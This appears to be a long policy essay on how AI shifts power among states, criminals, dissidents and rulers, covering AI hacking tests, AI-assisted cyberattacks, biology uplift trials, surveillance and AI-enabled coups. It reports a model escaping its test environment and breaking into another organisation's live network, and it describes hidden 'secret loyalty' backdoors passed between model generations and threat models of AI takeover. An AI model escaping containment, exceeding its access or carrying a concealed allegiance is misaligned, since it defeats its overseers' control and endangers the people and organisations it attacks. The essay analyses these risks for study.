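Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the rate Ord used for a software engineer, $168 buys less than an hour and a half of human work. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

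AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a customer of the public version could not expect the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the other limits of the test. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended, much as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. No security team was watching for intruders, and the network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. The test is therefore weak evidence about a bank whose staff respond to alarms all night, and is closer to the situation of a town council or clinic that has automatic defenses but nobody on duty.

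AI has also broken into a real network. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an incident in July in which a model escaped its test environment, found new flaws by itself and broke into another organization's live network. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in alarming its readers.

In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin.

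Extra money helps a hacker, but with diminishing returns. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, also from AISI, compared seven models on its two older ranges. Performance rose by a similar amount each time the computing budget grew by the same factor, with no sign of leveling off. An attacker who spends 1,000 times as much on one target therefore gains only about three times as much as one who spends 10 times as much. That pattern favors poorer attackers on a single target, but a state can use its money to attack more targets. At $168 each, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 attempts on networks like Zero Energy.

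### What criminals and spies have done with it

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and had threatened to publish it. That November, the company described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It said Claude did most of the work in attacks on about 30 targets, a few of which succeeded. Claude also sometimes invented passwords that did not work, so the spies had to check its results.

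Governments have since confirmed attacks of this kind. Of the first five attacks with AI agents that Switzerland acknowledged, four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). In December the FBI warned that hackers were also using agents against governments and police forces, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

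The most complete count, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), is an online database of published reports. It lists 289 attacks between January 2023 and November 17, 2026 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. In most of them AI only assisted a person, for instance by writing code. AI carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of 80 from 2025 and 79 of 177 from 2026. Some of this increase must come from investigators looking harder, and only 57 of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers. The database is also least likely to include the most skilled attackers.

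Small-time criminals and state agencies both use AI. An AI agent mainly saves labor for a spy agency, which already employs hackers, but it gives a lone thief a skill he didn't have.

### Can defenders patch in time?

Defenders can use the same models to search for flaws. AISI tried several on its own systems, and each found problems worth fixing. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said AI would improve defense over time but warned that it was already making attacks faster and more sophisticated (Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk*).

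Garfinkel and Dafoe had worked out in 2019 why the order might run that way. Their model concerns "zero days", flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's defenders don't. Suppose a system contains N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defenders find D. As long as neither side finds all of them, the attacker can expect to hold

S = A × (N − D) / N

zero days. The fraction is the share of flaws that the defenders have missed. When both sides search only a little, they tend to find different flaws, so nearly everything the attacker finds is usable. When both search a lot, the defenders have found most of what the attacker finds. Cheaper AI searching works like more effort on both sides.

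The table applies the formula to a system with 100 flaws. In the third column, the attacker is a small group that can put in only a tenth of the defenders' effort. The last column drops the assumption that defenders fix every flaw they find and assumes they fix only 80 percent in time.

| Flaws the defenders find | Zero days, equal attacker | Zero days, small group | Usable flaws, small group, slow repairs |
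|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

If defenders repair flaws quickly, the small group has the most opportunities when defenders have found half the flaws, and its opportunities then fall to zero as they find the rest. Criminals often need only one usable flaw, and if repairs are slow, the group still has two after defenders have found them all, which is more than it had at the start.

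Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-run effect of automated searching ambiguous, because automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which helps defenders. Open models lag behind the newest ones, which should help defenders further, since those with newer models can find most of the same flaws before criminals do. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but companies release new code every day, so defenders have to keep searching to avoid falling behind.

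Attackers exploit slow patching. Google's researchers found an AI framework that wrote and launched attacks without human input, using flaws for which patches already existed (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI and a large number that don't. It also expects intrusion tools to reach more state and non-state actors.

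OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, with tighter safeguards for the public and fewer restrictions for approved security workers. If open models stay four to seven months behind, the gap AISI measured in hacking, criminals will be able to download a comparable model between about March and June 2027. A large bank can probably strengthen its defenses in that time, but a poor country's health ministry, with three technicians and ten-year-old servers, may not be able to. Easier hacking therefore weakens some incumbents much more than others, and the weakest states are the most vulnerable to foreign gangs.

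### Weapons that need skilled hands

Even rich groups with scientists as members have failed with biological weapons. In the early 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent years and a great deal of money trying to use anthrax and botulinum toxin, and as far as investigators could establish, it made nobody seriously ill. The sect did kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but with sarin, a chemical weapon. Biology depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

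Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI can replace that knowledge. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. A random half could use the internet and the leading models of the time, without safety filters, while the others had only the internet. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions. Together, the tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and participants worked with a harmless virus.

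Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did better at growing cells, the easiest core task, with 69 percent succeeding compared with 55 percent of the group without it. They also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

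The trial could have missed a real effect because fewer participants finished the core tasks than expected. Hong and colleagues had chosen the sample size expecting about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. A better estimate, from pooling all the tasks, is that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The results are therefore strong evidence against a tenfold improvement, but are compatible with anything from a small loss to more than a doubling.

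The participants were also beginners with four hours' training in using AI, while a determined group might include someone who knows some biology and can spot a wrong answer. However, Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so finishing them would not show that anyone could carry out a whole project alone.

Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, gave more worrying results. According to the model's system card, people using it wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as those written by people with only the internet. The two results are compatible, because a good written plan doesn't give anyone the practical skills to carry it out. Hong and colleagues think that tests of knowledge may overstate what beginners can do in the lab.

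Models have improved a great deal since the trial, whose participants could use its newest model, Claude Opus 4.1, only in the last week. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for help with novel ones. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. Companies set these thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, so they have reason to act before anyone has shown that a beginner can succeed. Governments that want to know whether beginners can succeed will need new laboratory trials with current models.

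### One cheap weapon

A 1.4-fold improvement would be modest in most fields, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) why a modest average might be little comfort. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, and Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made one by heating sand in a microwave oven.

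He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he called the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, no global authority can settle the most serious problems, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody would use such a weapon.

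The danger depends on how many people can do the thing. If n people each have a chance p of using a weapon in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that each year one in a million people who can make a catastrophic weapon would use it. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 0.1 percent if 1,000 people know how to make one and 63 percent if a million do, even though people are no more malicious. A technology that made insurgents slightly weaker on average, and so seemed to favor states, could still lead to catastrophe if it also let more people make such a weapon.

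The rate of deaths in war shows no clear trend over centuries despite enormous changes in weapons, which some people find reassuring. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to Maxwell Tabarrok, objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between attack and defense. Deaths also depend on how often people choose to fight. And if Bostrom is right that some technology could destroy the civilization that invents it, the record before that invention would look just as calm as if no such technology were possible.

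Bostrom did not claim to know that a black ball exists, and nobody has a sound way to estimate the odds. His argument is weaker if protective inventions, such as vaccines, tend to arrive in time. The hypothesis is most useful as a reason to watch a few extreme possibilities separately from the general balance of power.

Orwell expected cheap weapons to weaken governments, but a cheap enough weapon of mass destruction could strengthen them. Bostrom thought a society might survive such a weapon only with extremely effective policing, and gave the example of one in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. He acknowledged that a government could abuse such powers. Frightened citizens might accept them anyway. In 1999, Japan passed a law that let the authorities closely monitor Aum's successors, after an attack that killed far fewer people than the ones Bostrom had in mind.

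### A newsroom on a laptop

Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, an American organization that supports dissidents, makes the most hopeful case for small groups. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026), he argues that activists have plenty of ideas but too few staff, and that AI assistants fill the gap. His foundation has trained dozens of activists, including Srdja Popovic of Serbia and Leopoldo López of Venezuela. Some have built online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet is down. In *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (Journal of Democracy, July 2026), he estimates that projects that used to cost $10,000 or $100,000 now cost $10 or $100.

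Gladstein's main concern is privacy, since governments can demand the questions people have put to a closed model, or spies can steal them. Many activists also can't pay, because they have no credit card that an American company will accept. A downloaded model needs no account and sends nothing to anyone. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organization, likewise thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

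Most of the achievements Gladstein describes probably didn't depend on private models. He traces the breakthrough to January 2026 and the agent program OpenClaw, which works with rented models such as Claude and ChatGPT as well as open ones. He concedes that models small enough for a phone can't run the kind of agent activists need, and the hardware for the best open-weight model costs more than most dissidents will ever have. For now, an activist often has to choose between a strong assistant whose conversations a company can read and a private one that is much weaker. Falling prices should make that choice easier every year.

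His evidence is also one-sided. It comes from an organization that trains activists and chooses which successes to describe, and he does not compare these activists with similar groups that did not use AI. He lists projects that activists made, but it is harder to establish whether those projects freed a prisoner or changed a vote.

Running a model at home doesn't protect it from the police. Amnesty International reported in December 2024 that Serbian authorities had unlocked activists' and journalists' phones with forensic tools and installed spyware on some of them. A personal agent is even more useful to police than a phone, because it may hold its owner's plans, contacts, passwords and months of conversation. Encryption helps only until an officer forces the owner to unlock the machine. China has blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, since 2023, although Gladstein writes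 that nobody can stop a person from downloading a model from it. Chinese citizens can still get open-weight models from domestic sites, where the authorities can see who downloads what.

The state can use the same tools to read what activists publish and to identify them. Gladstein doesn't dispute this, and replies that activists who refuse AI will face an AI-equipped government without it. That is a good reason for an individual dissident to use AI, but it does not show that dissidents as a group will be better off.

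Easier organizing may also weaken movements in a way that better models won't fix. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that social media had let protesters fill a square within days without first building an organization. Members of older movements spent months arranging transport, meals and volunteers, which taught them to make decisions together and trust one another. A government could see from a large march that thousands of people were already committed. If one person with an agent can produce the posters, website and press releases overnight, a ruler can infer much less from the same output about how many people will turn up next week. Movements that use the saved hours to recruit members would avoid that problem.

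### Harming a state and replacing it

In April 2022 the criminal gang Conti crippled the computers of Costa Rica's finance ministry and attacked many other public bodies. Tax and customs systems were down for weeks, and the new president declared a national emergency. The gang said it intended to overthrow the government, but Costa Rica refused to pay the ransom. Conti broke up within weeks, and the government stayed in office.

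The gang could stop customs officers from doing their jobs, but it couldn't collect a tariff. AI widens this difference because attackers can tolerate far more errors than governments can. An AI agent that breaks into one network in 20 is very useful to a thief, who can ignore the 19 failures. A tax office that got 19 assessments in 20 wrong would collapse, and even one wrong in 20 would cause constant disputes.

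AI could still help a movement that already controls territory. A model running on a laptop could keep its accounts, translate its notices and draft rulings on land disputes. Before 2021 the Taliban ran courts in rural Afghanistan that many villagers preferred to the government's, partly because they decided cases quickly. A model might have written the rulings faster, but the Taliban would still have needed armed men to enforce them, which was part of why people obeyed.

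Peaceful dissidents usually want to change who runs the state. They need the clerks, judges and soldiers to stay at their posts and stop obeying the old rulers, as enough of them did in East Germany in 1989. An AI assistant can help an activist write to those people, but that won't help the dissidents if the government no longer needs them.

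## How could AI help a regime hold on to power?

A government that could run without clerks, judges and soldiers would have little reason to worry about whether they obeyed, but no government can do that yet. In August 2024, Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina of Bangladesh fled the country after weeks of protest. Her security forces had killed hundreds of people, but the army's generals decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Several recent arguments about AI concern what rulers would do if they no longer had to fear such refusals.

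### Fewer people to persuade

A ruler needs many people to carry out an order. To arrest a protest organizer, for example, someone has to identify the organizer, someone has to sign the warrant, and armed people have to make the arrest. Any of them can delay, leak the plan or refuse, and soldiers can change sides. A ruler who expects this pays them well and avoids orders that too many of them would reject.

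AI weakens this check by reducing the number of people needed to carry out an order. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 police officers and needs 6,000 of them to clear a square. He fails if more than 4,000 refuse. If cameras, drones and software let 1,000 officers do the same job, he can pick the most loyal tenth of the force and succeed even if everyone else refuses. The other 9,000 also lose bargaining power, much as Andreski's conscripts did when armies shrank. The ruler gains these advantages well before machines can replace every officer.

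A regime that uses AI to hold on to power has to pay to run it, though the cost of training it hardly matters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At $18 an hour, keeping 100,000 robot guards on duty around the clock would cost about $16 billion a year, which only a rich state could afford. Many poor states could afford the same force if the price fell below $1 an hour, because it would then cost less than $900 million a year.

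*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the usual view that firearms shifted power from knights to large armies, but disagrees with Orwell about expensive weapons. It argues that modern arms cost so much that, among great powers, only governments with wide popular support could afford enough of them. Cheap smart weapons, it suggests, will probably end this advantage. A state's output of arms might then no longer depend on its popularity, robots might carry out orders that human soldiers would resist, and finding dissenters might become cheap. Rulers have long recruited police from a different ethnic group than the people they control, so that the police feel little sympathy for them. The post argues that autonomous weapons would give any ruler similarly unsympathetic enforcers on a large scale.

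The parts of this argument need very different levels of AI.

| Whom the ruler needs | How they can resist | What would replace them | State of the technology in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informers and censors | Look away, leak | Software that matches faces and reads messages | Already in use |
| Clerks and tax officials | Delay, leak, resign | Agents that handle files and decisions | Agents do parts of the work, and people check it |
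| Police and soldiers | Refuse to shoot, change sides | Machines that can hold a street and make arrests | Drones can watch and kill, but people still do the rest |
| Workers and taxpayers | Strike, hide income, demand a vote | An economy that runs mostly on AI | Far beyond today's systems |

### Cameras and crowds in China

There is a good statistical study on the first row. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government control unrest. They collected 9,267 news reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and nearly three million government purchasing contracts, including 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. They compared prefectures, the administrative level below the province, from one quarter to the next.

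Security agencies bought more of the technology after unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest, about 18 more incidents in a quarter, preceded a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in contracts. That is roughly 0.7 of a contract, compared with the 1.7 that the average prefecture signed each quarter. Some other local change, such as an economic boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues also looked only at unrest they could predict from the weather. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. But their method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24, so the lower figures are safer.

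Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing unrest in prefectures with more and less AI would be misleading. "AI-tocracy" instead finds that weather that usually brings people onto the streets had a weaker effect where the police already owned more AI. Each extra standard deviation of past AI purchases cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and by at least half where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools. The second result counts against the idea that better-run places simply buy more technology and have fewer protests.

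The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. With all the controls in place, the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a cut of about half. The study also relies on news reports, so if police prevented coverage of a protest, they would appear to have prevented the protest itself. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors mostly leave reports of local unrest alone, and that they found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of events.

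Beraja and colleagues' finding about police staffing is the most relevant to the loyalty argument. A year after a police department bought facial recognition, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of its recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. Chinese police forces were therefore already replacing some patrol officers with a smaller number of staff who monitor screens. This is still far from a police force that needs no officers, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

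Protests still happen in China's heavily monitored cities. In November 2022, crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and elsewhere to oppose the government's Covid restrictions. Police later traced and questioned many of those who took part, but within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions. Surveillance evidently made it easier to punish individual protesters, but the government still conceded to them.

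### Reading everybody's messages

The study ends in 2020, before language models could read and summarize text well. Governments that wanted to follow private conversations still needed people to read them. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and a larger number of informers for a population of 16 million.

If each of 16 million people wrote 2,000 tokens a day, or about 1,200 words, a government could have Kimi K3 read all of it for $96,000 a day, or about $35 million a year, at the list price of $3 per million input tokens. That is less than $400 a year for each person on the Stasi's payroll. This requires no advance in AI, and if a state runs an open-weight model on its own machines, a foreign company cannot cut off its access by closing its account.

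A government that uses AI to read people's messages still needs access to them, which is easy where domestic companies carry them and hard where people use encrypted apps. It also has to act on what it finds. In a country of 16 million, software that wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day would give the police 16,000 false leads. A court would not tolerate that, but a secret police force might not mind much, because people who know that the software makes mistakes have another reason to keep quiet.

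### Evidence from other countries

Chinese companies sell these tools abroad. Beraja and colleagues found that a facial-recognition company became about three times as likely to start exporting after it won a contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that Iran was using drones and facial recognition to find women who broke its headscarf rules. That month Hungary's parliament passed a law letting police use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned Pride marches. In June around 100,000 or more people marched in Budapest anyway, and the police took no action against them. The police could have used the software to identify many of the marchers, but the government was not prepared to fine a crowd of that size.

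Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025), an annual survey by an American organization that promotes democracy, calls digital repression essential to the security of authoritarian regimes. Of its 21 measures of internet freedom, the one for manipulation of online information had worsened most consistently over 15 years. The methods of manipulation included AI-generated content, paid commenters who pose as ordinary users, imitation news sites, and influencers who praise the government without disclosing why. Paid commenters can quit or talk to journalists, so replacing them with a model is a small, inexpensive way for a regime to depend less on people's loyalty.

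Internet freedom declined for the sixteenth consecutive year, according to the 2026 edition of the survey described in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026). Iran imposed the longest nationwide internet shutdown the survey had ever recorded, during a year of mass demonstrations and then American and Israeli air strikes. Russia tightened its control of internet providers. Only 9.1 percent of the world's internet users live in countries the survey rates as free. The United States is still rated free, though its score has fallen substantially, partly because federal authorities have monitored activists online on a large scale.

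Much of this repression needs no AI. Iran's shutdown required control over a few companies, and it cut off shops and banks along with protesters. The shutdown suggests that the government did not trust its more selective tools to contain the unrest. AI could make such shutdowns less necessary by letting a regime keep the network running and remove or track only the people it fears.

Surveillance also has a poor record of saving rulers whose forces won't fight for them. Hasina's government in Bangladesh practiced what Freedom House describes as expansive censorship and surveillance, and it shut down the internet during the protests against her, but it still fell when the army would not defend it.

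### Machines with one master

Davidson and colleagues ask what happens once a ruler no longer needs that army. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they wrote that such AI was far beyond existing systems but could plausibly arrive within five to ten years. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company might be able to run between one million and ten billion copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. The range is wide mostly because of uncertainty about how much computation a brain performs.

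"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers, the first of which is an AI workforce with "singular loyalty" to one leader. In one example, a military under pressure from a rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. Its engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what the robots should do when the two conflict. The robots might then obey an illegal order from the president that human soldiers would have refused. A leader could also use loyal AI systems in the civil service to watch and harass opponents, and could replace strikers with AI after seizing power.

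"Secret loyalty" is harder to detect. An AI company's chief executive might have the company's systems build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models, which would then pass it on to their successors. Government offices and armies would buy those models after they had passed every test. Davidson and colleagues think this would be very difficult today because it would take a lot of technical work, which other employees would notice. It would become easier if AI did most of that work and few people were left to notice.

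The third danger is that a few officials or executives might have exclusive access to far better AI than anyone else and use it to plan a takeover, develop weapons or break into military networks. Anthropic had a mild form of this advantage with Claude Mythos Preview, which gave it a lead of about five months. Davidson and colleagues expect that leads could become much longer if AI speeds up AI research or if a government merges its country's developers into a single project.

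Obedient machines do not help every incumbent, because they can be used in a coup that overthrows a regime as well as one that preserves it. A president who already controls them can use them to cancel an election, but an autocrat who buys them may be giving the seller the means to replace him. Governments threatened more by mass protests than by their own generals would benefit the most, and their share has grown since the Cold War.

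A plotter would not need to automate the whole army. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Small automated units could therefore be dangerous years before machines could fight a war. This part of the argument requires the least progress in AI, although even a small unit would have to seize buildings and guard prisoners as well as fly drones.

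### When the state can live without taxpayers

A ruler also depends on people for money. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares a future economy built on AI to a rentier state, a country that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Most governments have a financial reason to provide schools, roads and reliable courts, because these make people more productive and so increase tax revenue. A government that gets its money from an oil field can neglect these except where the oil field needs them. If AI did most of the work, Drago and Laine argue, governments would get their revenue by taxing AI companies and the companies that use AI, and would lose their financial reason to invest in people.

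They expect this curse to be stronger than oil's. Oil companies still need workers, and oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy. AI that could do every job would need no workers and would not run out.

Money alone doesn't decide how well people live under an autocrat. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people remained extremely poor.

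Drago and Laine take their explanation from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan faced such a threat when he came to power, during a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar. If the explanation is right, fear of revolt can push rulers to provide for their people, much as dependence on taxes does elsewhere. People would then be in the greatest danger when their rulers neither need their taxes nor fear revolt. Drago and Laine think that advanced AI would bring this about by letting rulers spot nearly every threat and defeat armed uprisings with drones.

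Norway, the hopeful case, was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. The comparison with oil is therefore more worrying for existing autocracies and new democracies than for established democracies. However, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in 2011 that the link between oil and dictatorship mostly disappears when researchers follow the same countries over a long time.

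Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. AI could provide far less. If the US government had taken all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales in August 2026, when they were running at a combined rate of about $105 billion a year, it would have raised about 2 percent of what it normally collects. Taxes on businesses that use AI would add to this, but they are hard to separate from ordinary business taxes.

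### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that citizens could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it. States serve people's interests partly because people vote, and partly because states can't function without them. Tax collection, for example, depends on most people complying without force, and officials use their own judgment when they apply a rule. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than most people realize, since no society has ever been without it.

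A state could stop depending on its citizens through a series of reasonable steps. A ministry automates its paperwork to save money, and an army automates because its rival has. Crime may fall and services may improve. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones, and voters can't follow the result without AI of their own. By then the state would lose little by ignoring voters or withdrawing rights. People might lose control but stay comfortable, or, in the extreme case, the state might stop caring whether they survive.

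*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* objects that accounts of this kind assume continued progress in AI, which war, a chip shortage or a political backlash could interrupt. The objection applies more to the extreme outcome than to the mild one, because governments can already automate some paperwork with today's agents. Governments can also choose to keep people in particular jobs, such as judging cases or commanding troops, even if machines would be cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such choices would last, because a state that made them might fall behind its rivals.

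Britain and the United States kept voting rights after they stopped needing conscripts, which counts against the idea that people quickly lose their rights once a state depends on them less. But both governments still needed citizens to pay taxes and staff the police. No country has yet gone through a period when several kinds of dependence on its citizens weakened together.

### What a ruler would still depend on

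Commenters on the LessWrong post disputed its claim that robots could replace popular consent. One argued that the hard part of controlling a conquered country is convincing its people that the government is legitimate. If they aren't convinced, insurgents can wreck the mines, power lines and factories that made the country worth taking. The commenter thought no practical number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless the conqueror was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. Governments that shoot protesters take the same risk at home, and the commenter guessed that they lose the resulting struggle 5 to 20 percent of the time.

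Another commenter replied that rulers would need consent less if machines did the work. A state that depends on mines and data centers can fence them off and ignore the cities, while one that depends on offices and shops needs people to turn up. So the objection is strong for today's industrial economies but weaker for the economy Drago and Laine fear. Others thought the outcome depended entirely on whether a ruler was willing to kill on that scale. A massacre now requires thousands of people willing to carry it out, but with autonomous weapons it might require only a few.

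A regime that automates its police also depends on whoever supplies the chips, drones and updates. A foreign supplier can cut off deliveries, which is a risk for Myanmar's generals, who fly Chinese and Russian equipment. Downloaded models remove part of this problem, but the regime would still have replaced its dependence on many of its own people with dependence on a few companies and governments. This is probably worse for ordinary citizens, since the supplier may not care how the regime treats them.

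Enemies could also hack or capture automated forces. 80,000 Hours lists this as a possible route to a coup, in which one country or company with a large advantage in hacking takes control of many military systems at once. The danger is greater when robots run the same software, because they share its flaws. If each of 10,000 soldiers has an independent 1 percent chance of defecting, about 100 will defect and the army will survive. If 10,000 robots share software that has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw an enemy can use, the ruler has a 1 percent chance of losing all of them.

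Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Their advice is for democracies, but an autocrat who fears a coup could also divide his robots among rival commands, as many rulers already divide their troops. The rival forces would fight badly together, as Talmadge describes in human armies whose units are designed to check one another. The autocrat would also need people to run each command, and they could bargain with him.

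Such insiders may use the system for their own purposes. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI, if people succeed in controlling it, would not take bribes or build up its own following as human officials do, but the officials who operate it still could. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 people red, which barred them from traveling. These people were uninfected customers of failing rural banks, and many had planned to come to the city to protest about their frozen savings. The authorities punished five officials after the customers complained publicly and the story spread online. Although better surveillance might have caught the officials sooner, better censorship might have kept anyone outside the city from hearing about it.

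## Do all states gain, or only the countries and companies that build AI?

Like Myanmar's generals, US allies rely on foreign suppliers. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide because the US Commerce Department had ordered it to stop serving foreigners. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost the models without warning, and their governments could not use soldiers, police or tax revenue to restore the service.

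Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, call the United States and China producer states, because they host the companies that develop frontier models. Every other country is a dependent state to some degree, since it must get such models from abroad. AI may make a dependent state stronger against its own citizens and still leave it weaker against a producer state.

### Few owners at every layer

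A state that wants its own frontier model needs chips, data centers and people who know how to use them. The table shows how few owners there are at each stage. The chip and cloud computing figures come from *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a newsletter article from Governing Transformative AI. The business customer figure is an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026).

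| What | Who | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip sales by value, early 2026 | Nvidia | 83% | Governing Transformative AI |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC, in Taiwan | About 90% | Governing Transformative AI |
| AI compute | Three cloud companies | Over two-thirds | Governing Transformative AI |
| Compute for developing and running frontier AI | United States and China | About 90% | Woodward and Rogoyski |
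| The 50 top-ranked models | United States and China | All | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| American businesses' use of rented models | Three developers | About 88% | World Economic Forum |

The last figure is the weakest, since it covers one country and Menlo has invested in Anthropic, one of the three developers. The states that produce AI also depend on foreign suppliers. The United States relies on Taiwan for its best chips, and chip factories everywhere rely on machines from the Dutch company ASML. But the United States has far more leverage over Taiwan than most dependent states have over the United States.

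### Why rich states still depend on others

A middle power could pay for a laboratory that trails the leaders, and a few governments have much more to spend. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, more than Anthropic had available in October 2026. It has developed its own open-weight Falcon models and agreed on plans with the United States for a five-gigawatt data center campus. But the chips are American, and to get them the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on working with China.

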